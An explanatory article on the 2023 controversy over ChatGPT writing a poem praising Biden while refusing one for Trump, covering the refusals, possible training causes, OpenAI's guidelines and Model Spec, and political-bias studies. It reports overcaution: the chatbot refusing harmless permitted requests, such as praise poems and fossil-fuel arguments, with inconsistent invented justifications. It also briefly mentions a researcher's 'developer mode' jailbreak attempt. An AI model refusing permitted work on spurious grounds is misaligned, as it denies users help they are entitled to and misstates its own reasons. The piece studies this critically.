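# ChatGPT's poem for Biden and refusal for Trump, and the "woke AI" charge

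## The poem requests of early 2023 and the reaction to them

In late January 2023, users of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, began posting screenshots in which it wrote a poem admiring President Joe Biden but declined to write one admiring his predecessor, Donald Trump. Conservative commentators took this as proof that AI companies build left-wing bias into their products. They called such products "woke AI", using what was by then their usual word for progressive views they objected to.

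The argument that followed mixed up whether the refusal was real, whether anyone at OpenAI intended it, and whether chatbots lean left in general. The tests people ran in early 2023 are strong evidence on the first question but much weaker evidence on the other two.

### What ChatGPT was and why it refused things

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within two months it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the think tank Brookings. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (Levin, 2023) gives the example that a model trained on enough Christian prayers will follow "Our Father who art in" with "heaven". The training mix for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was about 60% crawled web pages, 22% curated web text, 16% books and 3% Wikipedia.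 The proportions for ChatGPT's own model may have differed.

A model fresh from this stage will also reproduce the abuse and dangerous advice that the web contains. Developers therefore give it a second, narrower round of training, called fine-tuning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts the model toward answers that such people would rate highly. A model also learns this way to refuse some requests, usually with an explanation. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, but that the model would sometimes comply with harmful ones or show bias. The model also refused requests it should have answered. Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* reported that OpenAI researchers had noticed this class of replies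 and called them "refusals".

The model generates a refusal word by word, just as it generates a poem. The reason given in a refusal is a plausible continuation of the conversation and need not match any rule that a programmer wrote. The model also picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates, a procedure called sampling, so the same request can get different answers on different tries. If the first words are "I'm sorry, but", a refusal will almost certainly follow. OpenAI warned in its launch post that repeating a prompt, or rewording it slightly, could change the answer. How much it changes depends on the question. Brookings found that ChatGPT always put June after May, but wrote a new poem each time it was asked for one about the same famous person.

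OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's model on 15 December, promising fewer refusals in its release notes, and again on 9 January, as Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* records. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022), an older article to which the news was added, reports a further update on 30 January. The notes for that update mentioned only facts and mathematics, but it came one day before the first dated tests of the poem requests, and two people who tried the same prompt a fortnight apart may have been using different models.

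### The prompts and the replies

On 31 January the fact-checking site Snopes published an article by Jordan Liles whose headline confirmed that ChatGPT had declined to write a poem admiring Trump but had written one for Biden. CIMPLE Explorer, a database of fact-checks, lists the claim as credible. That same day Henry Brechter, the managing editor of AllSides, a company that rates the political leaning of news outlets, opened a new account and immediately made both requests. He reported in AllSides' *Biased AI?* that he got the same results. Earlier messages in a conversation can steer later replies, but Brechter's account had no history.

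The version most people saw was tweeted on the morning of Wednesday, 1 February, and was worded differently, asking for a poem about "the positive attributes" of each man. ChatGPT refused the Trump request but called Biden "a leader with a heart so true", a line that USA Today quoted in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*. Semafor reported that the tweet had 29 million views.

Other people asked for poems "admiring" each man. Fox News described a screenshot from a Twitter user called Echo Chamber, who had typed "create a poem admiring Donald Trump" and been refused. The Fox host Laura Ingraham showed the same refusal on air alongside a Biden poem. The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias* noted that some commentators easily got a Trump poem after changing the wording slightly. According to Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'*, Fox's own reporters tried the "admiring"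 prompts in mid-February and also got a poem for Biden and a refusal for Trump. The Biden poem they printed opens with the same couplet as Ingraham's, so either the model repeated itself or Fox took the verses from the earlier screenshot.

What varied most was the excuse.

| When | Who reported it | Wording | Ground for refusing the Trump poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | AllSides | "admiring" | Trump's link to "divisive and controversial actions or statements" |
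| 1 February | *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, on the viral tweet | "positive attributes" | No content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature" |
| Early 2023 | Fox News, on Echo Chamber's screenshot | "admiring" | No capacity for "opinions or feelings about any specific person" |
| Mid-February | Fox Business | "admiring" | A duty to be neutral, with the offer of an objective poem about his legacy |

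In *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, someone reported asking for a poem "praising" Trump and receiving a reply about hate speech and people with a record of "divisive or harmful actions". On 31 January, another user pressed the chatbot to explain its refusal, and it answered that Trump was "widely associated with hate speech", according to the screenshot that Levin cites.

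These reasons are inconsistent. Some concern Trump in particular, while others would rule out a poem for any politician, yet ChatGPT wrote one for Biden. Alexander Zubatov, a conservative commentator who had been testing the chatbot since its launch, told Semafor that its disclaimers looked "hard coded". A message that engineers had written in advance would presumably have been the same each time, so the varied refusals are evidence against his reading, at least for the poems. But the model could still have learned a tendency to refuse during training, since one tendency can produce many different sentences.

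### When the refusals stopped

Reports conflict on when ChatGPT stopped refusing to write poems praising Trump. Thapa (2023), in *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi*, wrote on 3 February that the problem was already fixed, and printed part of a Trump poem as evidence. But about a month later, a writer for The College Fix, a conservative-leaning site on campus life, got the refusal again. *ChatGPT or Chat SOS?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT said it could not write a poem that "admires or criticizes any political figure", then wrote five stanzas admiring Biden less than a minute later. Brookings also got a poem for Biden and a refusal for Trump in mid-April, but got a Trump poem in early May. Levin found that by late June ChatGPT would readily praise Trump.

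Wording explains some of this. Thapa appears to have asked only for a poem *on* each leader, and the result was lukewarm, calling Trump's legacy "a subject of debate". The College Fix, by contrast, asked for admiration. But Brookings used the neutral "Write a poem about" and still got a refusal, ten weeks after Thapa had not, so wording cannot explain all of it. Chance or a change of model could account for the rest. Levin's screenshots came from GPT-4, a newer model that OpenAI had begun offering to paying users in March, so they don't show what the older, free version would have done that day.

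The refusals probably declined gradually and unevenly, with the last documented one in mid-April. ChatGPT showed signs of adjustment well before then. Kurt Mahlburg, a conservative writer, posted a complaint about unequal treatment on 1 February. Some days later he asked for one joke about Biden and one about Trump, and ChatGPT refused both in identical words. His article in The Daily Declaration, *Superwoke ChatGPT Busted for Bias*, attributes the change to mild tinkering by OpenAI. That may be right, but he tried only once on each occasion, so he could not have known whether the change was due to tinkering or chance.

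### How much one screenshot can show

A chatbot with no political bias could still produce the viral pattern of a poem for Biden and a refusal for Trump. If it randomly refused half of all requests to praise a politician, whoever the politician was, then asking it for a poem about each man would have four equally likely outcomes: two poems, two refusals, a poem for Trump alone, or a poem for Biden alone. The viral pattern would therefore appear in a quarter of all paired tries.

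Suppose instead that the chatbot refuses 90% of Trump requests and 10% of Biden requests. The pattern then appears in 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of paired tries. The lopsided chatbot is therefore a little over three times as likely as the erratic one to produce the pattern in a single paired try, so one genuine screenshot is some evidence of lopsidedness, but not much.

Showing a bias requires repeating the paired requests. Pairs in which the chatbot writes both poems or refuses both don't show which man it favors, so a tester can count only the mismatches. With the even-handed chatbot, each mismatch is equally likely to go against Trump or Biden, so the chance that ten all go against Trump is 1 in 1,024. Collecting ten mismatches from that chatbot would take about twenty paired tries, perhaps an hour's work, and none of the reports from these months describes anyone doing it for the poems.

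Social media posts could not substitute for them, because people post the results that strike them. If a thousand users each try one pair of requests on the even-handed chatbot, about 250 will get a poem for Biden but not for Trump, and about 250 will get the reverse. If only the first group posts screenshots, the public will see 250 examples of apparent bias against Trump and none of apparent bias against Biden. Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council for Ethics and International Affairs made this objection at the time, telling Vice that with such an open-ended system "you can pick and choose anecdotally". Another example in circulation supports his point. The Daily Mail had reported that ChatGPT, when asked to define a woman, replied with a passage on gender identity, but when Fox's reporters tried the question, it answered that a woman is "an adult human female".

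Snopes, AllSides, Fox and Brookings each tested the claim, already in circulation, that ChatGPT would write a poem for Biden but refuse one for Trump, and all four got that result. If the chatbot had been refusing both men half the time, the chance of that result would have been one in four for each test, and 1 in 256 for all four. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, since an outlet that received cheerful poems about both men might have dropped the story. Even so, ChatGPT did refuse such requests, and it did so far more often for Trump than for Biden.

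It is harder to say whether ChatGPT refused because Trump was a Republican or because of something specific to him. One participant in the forum thread guessed that it would readily praise Reagan or Nixon. Thapa got flattering verses about Narendra Modi, Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelensky, so its praise was not limited to progressives. But the journalist Rudy Takala reported that it would write a hymn to the Democratic Party but not to the Republicans, and songs for Fidel Castro and Xi Jinping but not for Ted Cruz or Benjamin Netanyahu. Takala's examples, if they were repeatable, would suggest that the refusals depended on party. Brechter tried a few more names for AllSides and could not work out what determined the refusals.

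### The first accusations and the replies

The charge that AI was "woke" predated the poem. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and since cut ties with it, tweeted that training AI to be "woke" amounted to training it to lie, and that the danger was "deadly". The Daily Beast's *Why Woke Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* traces his later interest in the subject to that tweet. The charge began to spread widely in January 2023 with an article by Nate Hochman, a staff writer at the conservative magazine National Review.

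In National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, Hochman made paired requests. When he asked for a story in which Trump beats Biden in 2020, ChatGPT objected that the narrative would be "based on false information", but it raised no objection to writing an equally false story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump. It would not write that Trump lost because of voter fraud, but it did write that Stacey Abrams, the Democratic candidate for governor of Georgia in 2018, lost because of voter suppression. It declined to explain how Biden was corrupt but fulfilled the same request about Trump. Hochman granted that many of the right-wing ideas he tried were wrong, but he objected to the double standard. He said he did not know whether it had been there from the start or was a recent change.

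His corruption pair changes only the name, which makes it a fair comparison. But the Georgia pair changes the office, the state and the alleged offence, so a model might treat the two requests differently for several reasons. Another sceptical user, the blogger Patterico (2023), reported in *Is ChatGPT Woke?* on 22 January that he had seen no real evidence of the kind conservatives were citing. He did find that he could lead the chatbot to two different answers on Xi Jinping by approaching the question in different ways.

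The best-known rebuttal, Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone 'Woke'*, did not really deny the skew. It argued that researchers had for years been documenting machine-learning bias against minorities, and that this bias was more serious because it was already hurting people. Police use facial recognition to choose whom to arrest, and the software had wrongly flagged innocent Black men. On this view, the refusals Hochman disliked were a by-product of efforts to stop such systems from harming people. Michel worried that the fuss over chatbots would distract from these harms. Os Keyes, a doctoral researcher at the University of Washington, added that no system can work for everyone, so whoever builds one makes political choices about whose values it will represent.

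Hochman replied the same day in National Review, saying that Vice scoffed at the idea that ChatGPT was biased while explaining why the bias was a good thing. He accepted Keyes's premise that no AI system can be neutral about values, but concluded that the public should therefore have a say in choosing them, and he doubted that it would choose OpenAI's. His example was ChatGPT's flat statement that transgender women are women. In a Pew survey from May 2022, 60% of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether a person is a man or a woman, up from 54% in 2017.

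By this stage the two sides agreed on more than either admitted. Both thought that the chatbot's answers embodied values and that neutrality was unattainable. They differed over which refusals protect people from harm and which shut down live political debate. Harm is a weak reason to refuse a poem praising a former president, which may be why the poem, rather than the stories about election fraud, became the standard example. A refusal to write about stolen elections could be defended as a refusal to spread falsehoods. Brechter pointed out that both men had held the same office and that both had been "divisive and controversial". He allowed that a refusal citing the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 might have been different, but ChatGPT had given no such reason.

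The controversy reached a wider audience in February. Musk called the viral tweet "a serious concern", and later that month he described ChatGPT's political replies and its refusal to argue for fossil fuels as "extremely concerning". Christopher Rufo, the activist who had led campaigns against critical race theory in schools, shared the phrase "woke AI" with his half-million Twitter followers. Fortune (2023) reviewed the controversy on 1 March and used the Trump refusal to illustrate the charge. By then Musk had called for a "TruthGPT", some months before he started his own AI company.

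As the story spread, critics began to accuse OpenAI of deliberate bias. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The College Fix that OpenAI had "deliberately retrained" a more neutral chatbot to follow left-wing ideology. Zubatov suspected that somebody had a "thumb on the scale". Neither could point to an instruction or a training document, and Semafor's sources denied that OpenAI had ever made a rule about Trump. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a more modest claim in USA Today. He said that OpenAI had "overcorrected" in trying to avoid offensive output, and that this would matter a good deal if chatbots one day replaced Google and Wikipedia for looking things up.

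Liberal critics mostly responded by questioning their opponents' motives. Two Bloomberg writers said that attacks on Silicon Valley's politics were largely "in bad faith", and Flux's *Right-wing figures are reusing their bogus complaints about the media* (2023) compared the campaign to coaches shouting at referees in the hope of a kinder call next time. It noted that Facebook had spent years placating conservatives after a weakly supported story about bias in 2016. This argument is worth considering as a forecast of how technology companies respond to pressure, but it has no bearing on whether ChatGPT had refused to write the poem.

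Cohen and Toch (2026), in *Hijacking algorithmic bias*, studied the "experiments" with ChatGPT that users posted on Twitter, now X, between February and June 2023. They sorted high-engagement posts by theme and used digital ethnography, the prolonged observation of how people talk and act online. Many of the viral posts came from academics and used an established liberal idea of algorithmic bias, one concerned with fairness and representation. Conservative users borrowed that argument's method of comparing how a system treats different groups. They applied it to right-wing positions and, according to Tel Aviv University's summary, *New paper in Information, Communication & Society*, above all to Trump. They often did so in a mocking or playful tone, and sometimes in coordination.

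Cohen and Toch call this "discourse hijacking". They argue that the liberal critique rests on an account of power in which bias matters because it deepens the disadvantage of people who already have little, whereas conservative posts often left power out and complained on behalf of dominant groups. The term "hijacking" implies that the concept had a rightful owner. Hochman's January reply, which appeared in a magazine before the period they studied, was also about power, specifically the power of a few technology firms to settle public disputes by default. This part of the case may not have spread well through screenshots. Posts with high engagement also overrepresent striking results, because people tend to share those. Such posts suit a study of what people saw and argued about, but they cannot show how often ChatGPT treated the two sides differently.

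## Explanations, OpenAI's first rules and the first studies, 2023 to 2024

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect how it had trained ChatGPT, so critics and defenders had to infer the cause of the Trump refusals from the replies and from what the company disclosed. Some blamed a rule written by staff, and others blamed the politics of the people who rated the model's answers. Another possibility was that training against hateful text had accidentally made the model avoid Trump.

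### Where the refusal could have come from

The varied wording of the refusals counts against Zubatov's idea of a hard-coded message, but staff could have intervened less directly by telling raters to mark down praise of Trump. The trained model would then have refused in many different words. The OpenAI insiders who spoke to Semafor denied that any rule or training was aimed at Trump, which would exclude this possibility too. They were anonymous and defending their employer, so their denial is weak evidence by itself. But they also said that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't explain the refusals, which would be strange if OpenAI had written a rule to cause them. The denial still allows for a general rule that named nobody but affected Trump more than Biden.

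The best public description of OpenAI's raters concerns InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor. OpenAI hired 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) explains that they scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality and then ranked all the answers to the same prompt. Forty people is few enough for shared tastes to matter. If most of them disliked flattering verses about Trump and ranked a polite refusal higher, the model would learn to refuse even if nobody had planned it.

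Levin dismissed this explanation. Most of the testers, he wrote, were Kenyans earning as little as $1.32 an hour, who could not have taught the model "nuanced views about intersectional feminism" even if they had wanted to. He seems to have confused the people who ranked the chatbot's replies with Kenyan workers who did a different job. Those workers became known through a TIME investigation in January 2023. Its reporter, Billy Perrigo, told Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) that they read snippets of text and sorted them by type of toxicity, such as violence or sexual abuse. Their labels were used to train a detector for toxic language. According to the passage of TIME's report that FlowingData (2023) quotes, the detector was meant to check ChatGPT's output and filter it before it reached the user. The Kenyan workers' pay and background are therefore not evidence of the politics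 of the people who ranked the replies. OpenAI later called the make-up of its reviewers a potential source of bias.

Semafor offered over-generalised caution as "one possible explanation", and Levin explained it in more detail. Raters mark down hateful answers. The model can't learn a separate rating for every possible sentence, so it learns which features of a text tend to get low ratings. A lot of the abuse on the web is about Trump, so his name could become one of those features. The model would then treat even a harmless poem about him as risky.

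Levin added a reason why this would hurt conservatives more. Far-right writers often prove their commitment with slurs and threats, mixed with praise for Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites. Far-left extremists are usually more guarded in public, and they rarely admire Biden. A model trained to avoid slurs would therefore also tend to avoid ordinary conservative positions, much more than ordinary liberal ones.

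This account can explain why the excuses varied and why ChatGPT reportedly refused to write a song for Ted Cruz. It is harder to reconcile with the flattering verses about Vladimir Putin, whose name must appear near plenty of violent text. Perhaps the refusals stem from abuse on American political forums, where Putin is a minor figure. Testing this would require counting how often each politician's name appears near hateful text in the training data and checking whether refusals rise with the count, but OpenAI has not released the data.

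Levin's main evidence was ChatGPT's "hate speech" explanation. But ChatGPT cannot look up how it was trained, and a user who demands a reason will usually get one. Other questions got very different answers. In *More human than human* (2023), Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues tried to force ChatGPT into a "developer mode" in which it might disclose biased data or hidden instructions. It replied that OpenAI had taken every reasonable step and that both it and the company were unbiased. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Danger in the Machine*, ChatGPT mostly claimed to have no political orientation when the researcher David Rozado asked it directly. Anyone who accepts the hate-speech explanation as evidence about training should accept these denials too.

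### OpenAI's replies and the reviewer guidelines

On the day the screenshots went viral, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that the company was working to make the default settings "more neutral" and to let users adjust the system to their own preferences "within broad bounds". He added that this was "harder than it sounds". By 3 February he had also acknowledged "shortcomings around bias", as Business Insider's *Sam Altman's big problem?* (2023) reported.

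OpenAI gave a fuller answer on 16 February in a blog post, *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), where it likened building a model to training a dog rather than to ordinary programming. Reviewers rate sample answers according to written guidelines, and the model generalises from their ratings to requests that nobody foresaw. OpenAI conceded that many complaints about biased or offensive answers were valid, but said that its guidelines forbade reviewers to favor any political group and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". It did not mention the poems, but it admitted that ChatGPT sometimes refused things it shouldn't and promised reviewers clearer instructions about "controversial figures and themes".

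OpenAI also released the part of the guidelines that dealt with politics, a three-page document dated July 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches initiative to improve ChatGPT after it went rogue* (2023). OpenAI had updated it in December, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, according to Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023). The main instructions, according to The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*, were that on controversial topics the model should offer to describe the views of different people and movements. It should not take a side, such as that of a political party, or judge one group as good or bad.

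The published instructions do not cover poems. The closest one says that the model should generally fulfil requests to "write an argument for X" unless they are inflammatory or dangerous. The guidelines define those words narrowly, as promoting ideas or acts that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide, slavery or terrorism. A poem admiring Trump does not meet that definition. However, the guidelines also bar the model from producing "content attempting to influence the political process", and a strict reviewer might have applied this to any poem praising a politician. The guidelines could therefore justify writing both poems or refusing both, but not writing Biden's and refusing Trump's.

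The mismatch is plainer with fossil fuels. The guidelines give "an argument for using more fossil fuels" as an example of something the model should write without qualifiers, yet ChatGPT had been refusing that request. OpenAI may have added the example in December because of those refusals, in which case the raters who shaped the first version never saw it. Either way, ChatGPT was not following the company's written policy in early 2023.

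This partly supports OpenAI's claim that the one-sidedness was unintended, but the company published only some of its guidelines and chose which ones while under attack. Written rules also don't show how people applied them. According to the blog post, some guidance was as broad as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Many people in 2022 considered Trump controversial but saw Biden as simply the president. Reviewers who shared that view could have marked down praise of Trump in good faith, and the model would have learned a partisan difference from a nonpartisan instruction.

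Some of ChatGPT's excuses fit this account. The Peak's *Not even ChatGPT can escape American politics* reports that it declined to write a poem about another right-wing politician, saying it could not discuss controversial figures. ChatGPT's excuses are poor evidence, though. OpenAI's promise of clearer instructions on this subject is better evidence, because the company was in a position to know where its instructions had gone wrong.

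Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was blunter than Altman. "We made a mistake," he told The Information, shortly after Musk confirmed he was planning an "anti-woke" rival. Benzinga's *Musk Criticizes ChatGPT For Being 'Woke'* quoted him at greater length as saying the system "did not reflect the values we intended to be in there". He admitted to poor execution and to being slow to let users customise the chatbot, but not to a political aim. OpenAI published no broader statement of how its models should behave until the first draft of its Model Spec in May 2024.

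### Limericks and questionnaires

Robert McGee, an accounting professor at Fayetteville State University, was producing limericks with ChatGPT when he noticed that they seemed kinder to liberals than to conservatives. He then enlarged his sample to 80 for *Is Chat Gpt Biased Against Conservatives?* (McGee, 2023). According to a critical blog post, *ChatGPT Hobbyists*, McGee asked for "an Irish Limerick using the word" followed by one of 14 names, and judged for himself whether each result was positive, negative or neutral. All ten limericks about Trump were negative and all ten about Biden were positive.

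This is the closest anyone came in those months to repeating the poem test properly. If ChatGPT had divided ten kind and ten unkind limericks between the two men at random, the chance of all the unkind ones going to Trump would have been 1 in 184,756. McGee's politics may have influenced his scoring, but hardly enough to produce that split. His prompt didn't ask for admiration, and without that request ChatGPT apparently wrote about Trump readily.

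The limericks about other people suggest that party only partly explained their tone. All five about Greg Gutfeld, a libertarian Fox host, were positive, whereas the blog's author read those about Hunter Biden, the president's son, as mostly negative. McGee concluded that ChatGPT was generally slanted against conservatives. His sample can't support this, because most of his liberals were politicians and most of his conservatives were pundits or entertainers.

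Most academics used questionnaires instead. In January 2023 Hartmann and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich and the University of Hamburg, gave ChatGPT 630 political statements from voting-advice websites and the Political Compass, an online test of 62 statements. Respondents to the Compass choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and are placed on economic and social axes. The team concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", and Brookings helped to publicise the finding.

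*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) reviewed how such studies worked. Hartmann's team placed ChatGPT at about −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social one, both on scales from −10 to 10. To check whether the wording affected the result, the team reversed the order of the statements, changed their level of formality, negated them and translated them into Spanish, but tried each variation only once. Rozado got about −5 on both axes. A student thesis from the same month reported the same scores because it reused Rozado's results.

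Motoki and colleagues dealt with randomness much better. They put the 62 Compass statements to the model 100 times, shuffling the order in each round, and also asked it how an average Democrat and an average Republican would answer. The repetition mattered because the model's own answers to some statements ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They averaged the answers to each statement and calculated the correlation between the model's default answers and those it gave for each role. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.96 for the Democrat and −0.12 for the Republican, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. In tests about Brazil and Britain, the default answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those given for a supporter of Lula, the Brazilian president,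 and 0.98 with those given for a Labour supporter.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found serious faults in this work. In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, they pointed out that the model tested was text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use. The prompt also made the model list its own choice for each statement, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's. When another critic, Colin Fraser, put the Republican before the Democrat, the model's "own" opinions mostly agreed with the Republican's. If he was right, much of the 0.96 came from which party's answer was listed next to the model's own. Motoki's team had run a control with politically neutral questions, but it could not have caught this problem, because Democrats and Republicans answer such questions alike.

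Narayanan and Kapoor then put the same 62 statements to ChatGPT without forcing it to choose. GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and answered only five directly. GPT-3.5, which powered the free version, declined 33 and answered 24. When they insisted on a multiple-choice answer, both versions gave one about 80% of the time. Röttger and colleagues similarly found that models' answers changed when the researchers stopped forcing a choice, forced it in a different way or paraphrased the statements.

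A Compass score therefore describes a model under one particular set of instructions. The lean may still be real, and later tests kept finding it. *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) again placed both versions on the libertarian left, but it repeated the same test and so could not correct any faults in it.

Questionnaires are also limited because they record which statements a model agrees with, while the poem requests tested whom it would praise. A model could agree with every left-wing statement on the Compass and still write cheerful poems about both Biden and Trump. Narayanan and Kapoor considered it reasonable for a mainstream chatbot to decline to give opinions, but the poems show that refusals can favor one side. Narayanan and Kapoor's totals don't show whether ChatGPT declined left-wing and right-wing statements equally often.

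### What the training changed

Vilas Dhar, who runs a technology foundation, told Semafor that people had only themselves to blame for ChatGPT's answers, because it had learned from "the whole of human discourse". If the web were the only source of the slant, a model should show it before any fine-tuning. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from American opinion surveys to nine models from the developers OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and compared the answers with those of different groups of Americans. Four were base models, which had only learned to predict internet text. The developers had fine-tuned the other five to suit human preferences.

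The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while the fine-tuned models' answers were closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthier people. This suggests that fine-tuning is a source of the lean, though ChatGPT was not among the nine models studied, and some of the five fine-tuned models had been trained on examples rather than with RLHF.

For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 conversational models. Most of them scored left of center on most of the tests. Five base models scored near the center, which again suggests that fine-tuning causes the lean. But Rozado treated this result as inconclusive, because base models often answer such questions incoherently, and incoherent answers tend to average out near the middle. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he used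 three other methods and found a very mild left lean in base models too.

Rozado also fine-tuned models on politically one-sided text, and their scores moved in the direction he intended. A company could evidently make a partisan chatbot deliberately this way, or introduce a slant by accident if it didn't screen its training examples for politics.

Training for accuracy may also contribute to political bias. Levin mentions Rozado's speculation that it teaches models to favor established academic and journalistic sources, and with them the relatively liberal views common in those institutions. Fulay and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They studied reward models, which score answers in place of human raters during RLHF. After training on datasets of true and false statements, the models tended to score left-leaning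 political statements higher than right-leaning ones. Left-leaning statements may be more accurate on some subjects, or the datasets may be slanted, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A poem of praise is neither true nor false, so this mechanism explains questionnaire scores better than the refusal.

Fine-tuning probably produced much of the political lean that researchers measured in OpenAI's models of this period. The scores don't establish whether anyone intended it, because raters' preferences, vague instructions and training for safety or accuracy all affect fine-tuning and could produce similar results. The refusal to write a poem about Trump seems more likely to have been an accident of training than a deliberate rule, because the refusals matched OpenAI's written policy so poorly. To confirm that, a researcher would need the ratings OpenAI collected before January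 2023, which would show whether reviewers had marked down praise of Trump or the model had overgeneralized from training on something else.

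## OpenAI's revised rules and newer tests of political slant, 2025 to 2026

The guidelines OpenAI gave its reviewers in 2022 left room for ChatGPT to refuse a poem about Trump, as long as it refused one about Biden too. OpenAI's written rules no longer leave that room. In February 2025 it issued a revised Model Spec. The announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, placed new emphasis on intellectual freedom and on the principle that no idea is inherently off limits. According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, this revision introduced the line that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is itself "a form of agenda".

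A month earlier OpenAI had deleted the words "politically unbiased" from a policy paper, which looked like a retreat. The company said it made the cut to streamline the text and that objectivity remained central, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*. The February rules partly support the claim about objectivity, since they keep it as the default but let users switch it off. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticized the new rules, calling OpenAI "either naive or disingenuous" for implying that a chatbot could supply important context without entering the controversy.

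### What the Model Spec requires for a praise poem

The 27 October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule. A user, or a developer building a product on the model, can change a "user-level" default by explicit instruction, and context alone can override a "guideline". Objectivity is a user-level default. On moral questions such as euthanasia, the model should normally describe the main views without taking a stance, but it should argue for one side if asked.

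The example in OpenAI's rules closest to the poem is a request for a persuasive speech on why "Candidate X" is the best choice in an election. The approved response is to write the speech. The objective stance doesn't apply to creative work, so ChatGPT should write an admiring poem about Trump or Biden on request, without adding the case against him. It also shouldn't refuse because a subject is controversial. In another example, the model agrees to argue that Stalin was a good leader, while noting that his regime killed millions.

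The Model Spec still forbids some political content. A root rule bars material designed to manipulate the views of particular people or groups, such as a letter aimed at 32-year-old Black men to win their support for abortion bans. Another bars praise for extremist agendas that promote violence. Developers may make a chatbot one-sided, for example by telling it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, so an app that runs on OpenAI's model and praises only Democrats could comply with the Model Spec. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to deliberately compromise objectivity, a pledge it repeated in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

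The refusals of 2023 had also conflicted with OpenAI's written policy, so a clearer rule doesn't guarantee better behavior. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested compliance with the Model Spec using 596 short conversations that covered every part of it that applies to text. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Politics is only a small part of the Model Spec, so compliance on political requests could be better or worse than these overall rates.

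### OpenAI's test of its own models

OpenAI had already published a test devoted to politics in October 2025. That July, an executive order had told federal agencies to avoid "woke AI", and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that companies still didn't know how to comply. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the test, which has about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes in the United States. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded".

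OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader and had it look for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side of a question on which several views are legitimate;
- refusing to engage without a reason that the Model Spec accepts.

The last of these, refusal, was the fault in the Trump poem case, and OpenAI found it to be rare. The models more often voiced opinions, covered only one side or echoed a user's anger. Bias is scored from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models' worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models had cut bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote scored above zero.

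A score of this kind doesn't show which side a chatbot favors. A chatbot that voiced conservative and liberal opinions in equal numbers would do as badly as one that voiced only liberal opinions. OpenAI did report that charged liberal questions pulled its models further from objectivity than charged conservative ones. An article titled *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* complained that the company never defined "bias" and was really policing the chatbot's behavior. That is a little unfair, because the five faults amount to a working definition, but they do concern behavior more than which side the answers favor.

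OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that under 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, up to one in a hundred of those political responses could show bias under the same estimate. OpenAI acknowledged that the low rate partly reflects how seldom people ask slanted political questions, but it did not publish the rate for political conversations alone, which would be much more informative.

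### Anthropic's paired prompts

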